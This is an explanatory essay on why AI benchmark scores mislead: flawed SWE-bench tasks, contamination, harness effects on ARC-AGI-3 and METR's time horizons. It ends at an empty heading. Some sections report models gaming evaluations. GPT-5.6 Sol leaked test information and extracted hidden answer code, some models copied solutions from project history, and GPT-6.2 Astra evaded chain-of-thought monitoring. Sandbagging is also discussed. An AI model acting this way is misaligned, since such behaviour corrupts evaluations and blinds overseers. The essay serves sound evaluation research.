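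By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the remaining problems were responsible for the slow progress, and in February it published its answer in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 cases, the tests required details that were missing from the issue. One problem, from a code-checking tool called pylint, could be passed only by creating a function named get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned. In another 26 cases, the tests covered work beyond what the issue described. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug,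 but its tests also checked the fixes for two others. The remaining 7 had assorted faults.

The 59.4% does not apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and an unfair test is a good reason for a strong model to fail, so the sample was bound to contain an unusually high share of them. What the audit does establish is a minimum:

82 / 500 = 16.4%

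The true share may well be higher, because the engineers did not audit the other 362 problems. Some of those problems may have tests that are too lenient, which o3 would have passed without anyone noticing.

Even the minimum of 82 flawed problems is enough to make comparisons between the top models unreliable. If none of the 82 could be solved fairly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, and the best models were already at 80.9%. Some may be solvable, since OpenAI describes them as "extremely difficult or impossible". But whether a model scores 79% or 81% could easily depend on how well it guesses what a hidden test requires.

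### Had the models seen the answers?

A model can also pass an unfair test by remembering the original fix. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-problem benchmark, slightly more than the best score had risen in the preceding six months.

One of the 31 came from Django, a widely used tool for building websites. The hidden tests required a new option called edit_only, which the task description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added an option of that name around version 4.1. This shows that the model had learned about later versions of Django, but it does not prove that the model had memorised the benchmark, because a programmer who used Django every day might have remembered the same thing.

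To find stronger evidence, OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the details of each problem, including the official fix, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns. Another model judged how much each of the three revealed. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have included them in its questions, OpenAI checked the strongest cases for leaks.

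All three models had clearly seen some of the material. Given only a problem's ID number, Gemini produced details of the task and the corrected rule for valid usernames. Claude named the right file and function for another problem and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 reproduced an official fix from a short snippet of the description.

This is good evidence of contamination, and anyone with access to the models can try the published prompts. It is weaker evidence of how much contamination affected scores. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but it published no estimate of how many points this added. All of the evidence also comes from OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic and Google on this test. However, OpenAI reported contamination in its own model too, which it is unlikely to have done if it only wanted to discredit its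 rivals.

### SWE-bench Pro, the replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had introduced in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) promised harder, more varied tasks that would resist contamination by using code that models had not seen. The leading models did much worse on it at first, but the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

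The day after OpenAI's recommendation, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was that the tests were too easy to pass. In one task, the model was supposed to let users register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. Another task could be passed only with a wrong answer, because its tests predated a bug fix. The audit relied heavily on Claude's analysis of the code, but its random sample made it a better guide to the whole benchmark than a set of problems chosen for their difficulty.

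In July 2026 OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

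The faults included tests that were too strict, instructions that were misleading or left out requirements, and tests that accepted incomplete work. The engineers reported the last fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents found it in 4.1%. Neither group checked the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so some of those may also be broken.

The broken tasks would account for at most 34 of the 57 points in the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%. This estimate uses the engineers' higher count and the most pessimistic assumption, that models failed every broken task at the beginning and passed every one at the end. At least 23 points would still have to come from tasks that nobody had found to be broken. Memory or a better harness could explain part of those.

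The level of the scores is harder to believe than their rise. By the engineers' count, a model that solved every sound task and every task with lenient tests would score about 75%. The best reported score was 80.3%, so at least one model passed some tasks that the engineers considered unfair. It may have guessed the required names, since programmers follow conventions, or it may have had access to the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied the solution from the project's history during the test. This differs from contamination, in which a model has seen the answer in training, but it has the same effect on the score.

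OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, declared it obsolete, recommended SWE-bench Pro as its successor and then declared that broken too. Its own models were being tested throughout, and a company near the top of a leaderboard may prefer harder or different tests. The LessWrong audit partly eases this concern, because it reached a similar verdict on SWE-bench Pro five months earlier and did not praise OpenAI's choice. The named examples are also public, so programmers can check the code to see whether the complaint is fair.

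Tests that experts write from scratch also contain errors. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, which keeps most of them private to prevent contamination. This secrecy probably made errors harder to find. In June 2026 Epoch published an update, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected version of the hardest tier has 43 problems instead of 50, so scores from before and after the update aren't comparable.

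### What the scores can still support

A benchmark can give the same result every time and still be misleading. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reproduced the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro. This shows that OpenAI reported the score honestly, but not that the score measures programming ability.

Researchers call this second property construct validity, which means that a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions on which experts with PhDs average 65%. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It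 is weaker evidence about other sciences or open-ended questions, and it provides little support for claims about general reasoning, although some developers have used it to make them.

An Arena rating is good evidence that visitors to the site preferred one model's answers to another's, provided the margins of error don't overlap, the score is no longer preliminary and the model tested is the one on sale. It is much weaker evidence of what people in general would find useful, because software developers are overrepresented among the visitors and the site limits questions to 12,000 characters. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The rating is poor evidence of which company has the most capable model, because training a model to suit voters' tastes can raise its rating without making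 it more capable.

SWE-bench measures something closer to useful work. A high score is decent evidence that a model can fix many self-contained problems in existing software, and the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro within a year is decent evidence that models got much better at this. A gap of a few points between two leading models isn't enough to tell which is the better programmer. Nor does a high score show that a model could replace a software engineer, who also has to work out what the problem is, discuss with colleagues whether to fix it, and deal with the consequences.

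## One model, two scores: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes AI benchmarks, published two scores for it on the same test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with one harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize did both runs itself on the same problems, which makes this an unusually clear case of how much the set-up can matter.

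### How the games work

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing changes until the player acts. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go", so general knowledge helps very little.

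*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) divides the games into 25 public ones for demonstration, 55 "semi-private" for testing commercial models and 55 fully private for a competition. Both of Astra's headline scores come from the semi-private games. ARC Prize has to send these to the developer's servers during a test, and it requires the developer to agree not to keep them.

The score depends on how few actions the player needs. For each completed level,

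level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among the people who completed that level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper prints the square outside the cap, which would allow a level score of 132%, but its text gives a maximum of 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring software, has the version above.

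Astra's 62.7% reflects both the levels it completed and the number of actions it took, so it is not the share of games it solved. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. A model that finishes the whole game but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%.

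The comparison with people also needs care. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48%. The scoring counts only actions in the game, so a model is not penalized for the computing it does between moves, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out.

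### What each harness let Astra do

The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry notes from one move to the next only by writing them in its reply. OpenAI examined the official harness in July and reported that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

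The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the developer built for its own model. For Astra, it kept the private reasoning between moves, in a form that ARC Prize could not read. It also used compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
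|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

At retail prices, the run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 per game, while the run that scored 62.7% cost about $475. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

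The two headline scores differ in reasoning effort as well as harness, because each is the best of six runs. At maximum effort the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for most of the gap. It is less clear which of the harness's features raised the score. OpenAI emphasizes the lost reasoning, but Astra still gained 61.5 points with reasoning effort set to "none", when it should have had little private reasoning to lose. Compaction may explain much of that gain, but the published scores don't separate the effects of the two features.

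Oddly, Astra also scored twice as high on the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low effort. A little reasoning may have been worse than none, or scores may vary a lot between runs. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test only once, so nobody can tell which from these figures.

The same policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says it shows only systems that cost less than that. All twelve Astra runs cost more than $17,000. ARC Prize evidently made an exception, and it should disclose such exceptions, because a model held to the limit might have scored higher with a larger budget.

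### Which score is fair?

ARC Prize considers the Standard score the like-for-like comparison between models, because every model gets the same interface. It also believes that a future AGI (artificial general intelligence) should need no more help than that interface provides. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

In March ARC Prize had been stricter and barred harnesses from its official leaderboard, because it worried that people would build their own knowledge of the games into them. It had some evidence for this. On a version of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had developed on a few of the public games. On another game it scored 0% either way. As the *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues, a score like 97.1% partly measures how clever the harness's designers were.

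OpenAI argues that a generic harness can make a model look worse than it is in use. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI then ran Sol on the public games and found that switching on retained reasoning and compaction raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex, and any customer who builds on its models can switch them on.

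ARC Prize's objection from March doesn't apply to these settings, because they contain no advice about the games. OpenAI is right that the Provider Adapter score better shows what its customers can get. Its recommendation that people compare models using tests with its preferred settings is less convincing. Each developer's memory features work differently, so such a test compares packages of model and software, which is useful to a buyer but doesn't show which model is better.

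The Provider Adapter seems the better choice for comparisons with people, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago. With this harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own programs. Astra wrote a maze solver for the game with the guards, then added code to predict their patrols. ARC Prize doesn't treat that set-up as comparable with its human tests, because the people had no such tools.

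A comparison between two models should use scores from the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% spread widely after the launch, and admits that The Next Web had published it too. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

There is no equally good comparison for the Provider Adapter. Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games, which ARC Prize describes as materially easier than the semi-private ones in its paper but as harder in its testing policy. With the official harness, Sol did better on the public games than on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper's description.

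The 99.9% looks less special next to results from other companies' harnesses. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, against 30.16% on the official test. The Next Web reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. These results are hard to interpret without knowing which games the companies used and how they designed their harnesses. Even a perfect score on the public games proves little, since ARC Prize itself released a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

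### Why there is no single "state of the art"

Anyone claiming the best result on ARC-AGI-3 therefore needs to state the model version, the harness, the budget and the number of attempts. On FrontierMath Erdős, a mathematics test from Epoch AI, two problems were solved at a fixed budget, but reportedly five were solved across all attempts. The total across all attempts is better evidence of what is possible, while the fixed-budget result is better evidence of what a user with that budget could expect.

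Whether Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked as the better programmer in early September also depended on the test. Terminal-Bench 4.0 covers software tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. At Astra's launch, ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reported scores of 57.9% for Astra and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. But on Artificial Analysis's own set of coding tests, Fable 5.1 scored 70 and Astra, using Codex, scored 67, according to The Next Web.

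Later that month Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* gives it 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 57.9% for Astra. The Astra figure is the same as the one from OpenAI's launch, so Anthropic probably copied it rather than running Astra itself. If so, the matching figure does not independently confirm Astra's score, and each company may have chosen the set-up for its own model.

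The leading models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 have since become too close to rank. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, then Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. Astra's own Provider Adapter scores varied by 3.2 points with reasoning effort, which is more than the gap between any two of these models. Their scores can be compared with Astra's 62.7% only if they came from the Standard harness. Smaller models still do badly, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%.

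### The earlier dispute over o3

A similar gap appeared with OpenAI's o3, though that time two different organisations ran the tests. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored over 25% on Epoch AI's FrontierMath, when other models were getting less than 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and when Epoch tested it that month, it scored about 10%.

Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, allowed more computing time or tested on a different selection of problems. OpenAI had also tuned the released version of the model for use in products. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, and outsiders could not work out how much each contributed because they could not run the December version. OpenAI's figure may have been accurate for the system it tested, but it was a poor guide to the one that customers got four months later.

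### Repeating a test later

Even a model that anyone can pay to use may be hard to retest a few months later, because its developer runs it on company servers and can update it without changing its name. Developers also retire old versions, after which nobody outside the company can check those versions' scores. Open-weight models largely avoid these problems because anyone can keep a copy.

The settings behind a score can be just as hard to recover. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Sol's score on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, but the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage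 points depending on the model version, the harness and the run. That may explain some of the changes, but Fable 5.1's initial drop of nearly ten points is larger than the variation OpenAI described.

Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI gave Fortune an innocent explanation, that the set-up often keeps changing until the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies should say what changed whenever they revise a published score. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more suspicious and used the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the number improves. They also complained that Astra's system card doesn't give the number of questions in OpenAI's internal test of how often the model makes things up. Without such details, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

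Testers also change their tests. Around the time it tested Claude Opus 4.8, ARC Prize rewrote the Standard harness's instructions to invite models more explicitly to carry notes forward. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* says ARC Prize would not retest six earlier models because this would cost an estimated $40,000. Those six presumably include the models that had scored 0.5% or less in March, so their scores and Astra's 62.7% don't come from exactly the same test. The change probably had little effect, since Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5%.

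ARC Prize does more than most to let others check its work. It publishes its testing code, the settings for each model and replays of every move. Outsiders can rerun the code on the public games, but they can't repeat the semi-private test behind Astra's two scores, because ARC Prize has to keep those games secret for the test to work.

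## A test at its limit: METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol

The nonprofit METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Its chart of these "time horizons" is among the best-known evidence that AI is improving exponentially. In June 2026 METR published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ranging from about 11 hours to over 270, but did not endorse any of them.

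### From human hours to a curve

A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that limits the influence of very slow ones.
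2. Staff choose a harness using a small practice set of tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set.
3. They fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the successes and failures, using the logarithm of human time.
4. They read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. For a task exactly as long as the horizon, t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%.

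Suppose a hypothetical model succeeds in 80% of its runs on one-hour tasks and 20% of its runs on 16-hour tasks. Going from one hour to 16 takes four doublings. The curve is symmetrical, so it crosses 50% after two doublings, which makes the model's horizon four hours. Its 80% horizon is one hour.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. Success varies a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

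METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

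### Three estimates for one model

OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol and its raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. METR started its usual test but found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic harness.

In its report on Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions, and the code revealed information about the tests used to score it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such behaviour, and several people review the suspicious runs.

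METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheated. It also calculated the time horizon with those runs discarded and with them counted as successes. The table compares the results with METR's estimates for two earlier Anthropic models.

| Model and treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |
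| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, runs with cheating discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what Sol can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut, but any cheating that METR missed still counts as success and raises the estimate. Discarding the cheating runs would be fair if Sol cheated at random, but a model may well cheat most on tasks it can't otherwise do. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so readers can learn very little from the estimate of 71 hours.

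Counting the cheating as success doesn't measure whether Sol can do the programming task. Extracting hidden source code takes skill, and that matters to anyone worried about hacking, but it is a different skill. The estimate of over 270 hours is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the three results to a bathroom scale that adds thousands of pounds when someone puts on boots, which would be a reason to doubt the scale.

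METR also warns that the wording of the tasks and the harness's instructions can affect how often a model cheats. So even the finding that Sol cheated more than other models partly depends on the set-up.

METR does not accept payment for risk assessments, though it acknowledges that developers give it access and free use of their models. For the Sol evaluation, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI approved embarrassing findings about its new flagship model, which suggests that the review was not very restrictive in this case.

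### Too few long tasks

Cheating affected Sol's result so strongly partly because METR has few long tasks. Its suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, only five of which would take a person 16 hours or longer.

Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a model succeeds in 80% of its runs on one-hour tasks, and that the only other evidence is five 16-hour tasks, which it either solves every time or never solves.

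| 16-hour tasks solved | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4 hours |
| 2 of 5 | about 8.5 hours |
| 3 of 5 | about 50 hours |
| 4 of 5 | no estimate, because success no longer falls with length |

One more success raises the horizon from 8.5 hours to 50. METR's real estimates are steadier because they use all the tasks. But once a model solves most of the long tasks, a few runs still determine where the curve crosses 50%, and that point may lie beyond the longest task in the suite. The test is then saturated, meaning that models score too high for it to distinguish between them.

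METR had tried to prevent this by adding long tasks to the current suite. When it introduced the suite in January, METR (2026) reported that these tasks had reduced the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But when METR added Opus 4.6 to the chart the following month, that model's upper limit was 66 hours, more than five times its estimate. Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

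In May METR added the early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The intervals for Opus 4.6, Mythos and Sol overlap too much to show which of the three is best at long tasks. The chart still distinguishes them from much older models, such as GPT-4, which has a horizon of four minutes.

Adding long tasks is expensive because people have to do them first. Timing three people on each of 20 week-long tasks would take 2,400 hours of skilled work, more than a year for one full-time employee. METR has therefore relied heavily on estimates of how long tasks take people. It had successfully timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its January suite that take eight hours or more.

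### A firmer trend than the individual horizons

Errors in the human times affect the estimated rate of improvement less than they affect any single model's horizon. If METR overestimated the length of every task by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long by that factor, but their doubling time would not change.

ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, whereas the reanalysis allowed for failed attempts, small numbers of testers and tasks with only estimated times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make them 2.3 times longer or shorter, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them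 by 28–47%. The blog post is pseudonymous and AI wrote practically all of its code, but the code is public.

The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the times for those tasks too short compared with those for the easy tasks and could change the doubling time. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues more broadly that the human testers were a very small and biased sample, drawn from the researchers' peers. METR says that most attended top-100 universities and that they average about five years of relevant experience. This does not make them typical programmers, but if the same people set the standard for every model, the bias affects the trend much less than it affects the horizons.

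The same proportional increase in task length may also not always reflect the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI, and that difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length.

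The rise from GPT-4's four minutes to o1's 40 minutes took 21 months, and most of it was in the easier range. The next rise, to 12 hours, took only 14 months, and nearly all of it was in the harder range. If Fithian is right, progress has sped up since the end of 2024 by more than the doubling times suggest.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report's full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the old suite.

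*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the leading models can complete reportedly doubles every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand, and "about a working week" is too vague to compare closely with the June results. The change of tasks could also explain part of any difference between Sol and Astra.

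Models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, which may explain why models are better at coding than at choosing a research question. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

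These tasks address a weakness of the old suite but are harder to score. A program can check whether software passes its tests, whereas METR's researchers have to judge whether an evaluation is useful, and others might disagree with them.

### Benchmark hours and working hours

A model with a time horizon of a working week may still be unable to do an employee's job for a week. METR compares its tasks to work done by a new hire or a freelancer, who has to learn things that an experienced colleague already knows. Its tasks also have clear goals and rarely involve other people. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

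OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. A rough extrapolation from the two October rates puts the 50% horizon at a little over two hours, compared with the working week reported for METR's new suite.

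The two numbers measure different things, so both could be right. OpenAI's tasks come from real projects, and its time estimates probably assume researchers who know those projects well. The figures come from OpenAI, but a company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to report that its agents fail at more than half of these tasks.

The writer Ramez Naam draws a harsher conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections of METR's 80% horizon are 33 and 41 times as long. But those projections are estimates based on scores on a general capability index, not METR measurements. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's data himself to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He acknowledges that METR expected an expert to finish some tasks up to ten times faster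 than its testers did. That factor would reduce the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about threefold. Naam's figures are a good reason not to treat METR's hours as hours of ordinary work, but they don't show that the progress on METR's tasks isn't real.

### Can a test show what a model cannot do?

Safety decisions often depend on an upper bound on a model's abilities. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that none of the models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR had already concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's more serious "Critical" threshold.

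Many researchers doubt that a test can establish the most a model can do. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, but it may also fail because of a poor harness, too little computing time, a faulty task or a lack of effort. On this argument, a test result is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

Failures are more informative than this implies, although the logic is correct. To rule out other explanations, METR tries to fix failures unrelated to ability, checks that models had enough computing budget and repeats every task. If a model with good tools still fails nearly all four-hour programming tasks, it is very unlikely to complete most 40-hour tasks of the same kind, because a long task usually contains steps at least as hard as the short ones. This reasoning worked well for o3 because the suite had plenty of tasks longer than o3's 110-minute horizon.

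The inference from a model's failures to its limit is much weaker across different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The inference also requires failures, and the best models fail very few tasks in the old suite. As Lee explains, METR has to bracket a model between tasks it can do and tasks it can't.

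For Sol, METR therefore relied on scores on other benchmarks, which came from the model's own developer, OpenAI, and on its judgment that the model was unlikely to be far above the long-term trend. The trend is reasonable evidence for an ordinary new model, but it is least reliable when a model is unusually good, which is when an upper bound matters most. Even so, METR's conclusion was probably correct, since OpenAI's agents were still failing more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, four months later.

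Cheating also undermines the lower bound. A model that copies the expected answer passes without showing that it can do the task, so a pass is evidence of ability only if testers can see how the model reached its answer.

### When a model recognises the test

All these arguments assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognizes it is being tested (evaluation awareness) could behave more cautiously than usual, or deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging especially undermines upper bounds on ability, because more computing time or a better harness won't necessarily reveal what the model withheld.

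METR observed that Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and argues that future versions will always know when they are in a test unless OpenAI changes course. His claim goes beyond the evidence, since more signs of awareness in one version do not establish that a later one will recognise every test.

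Awareness of being tested also doesn't prove that a model is holding back. Mowshowitz notes that scores on some of the biology tests fell slightly and raises the possibility of sandbagging. A small fall could equally come from variation between runs or changes in training, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

METR found Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. OpenAI had not trained the model to make its chain of thought look better. Such training would have given the model a reason to hide its intentions. But METR said it might worry more if a later model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, an ordinary test before release cannot show whether that has happened, and outside evaluators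 would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

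## The nearest thing to a common record: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and developers rarely test their models on the same ones. So no single test gives useful scores for every leading model from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in 2025 to get round this by combining results from many tests on one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index uses 41 benchmarks, and the code is public.

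### How the index joins different tests

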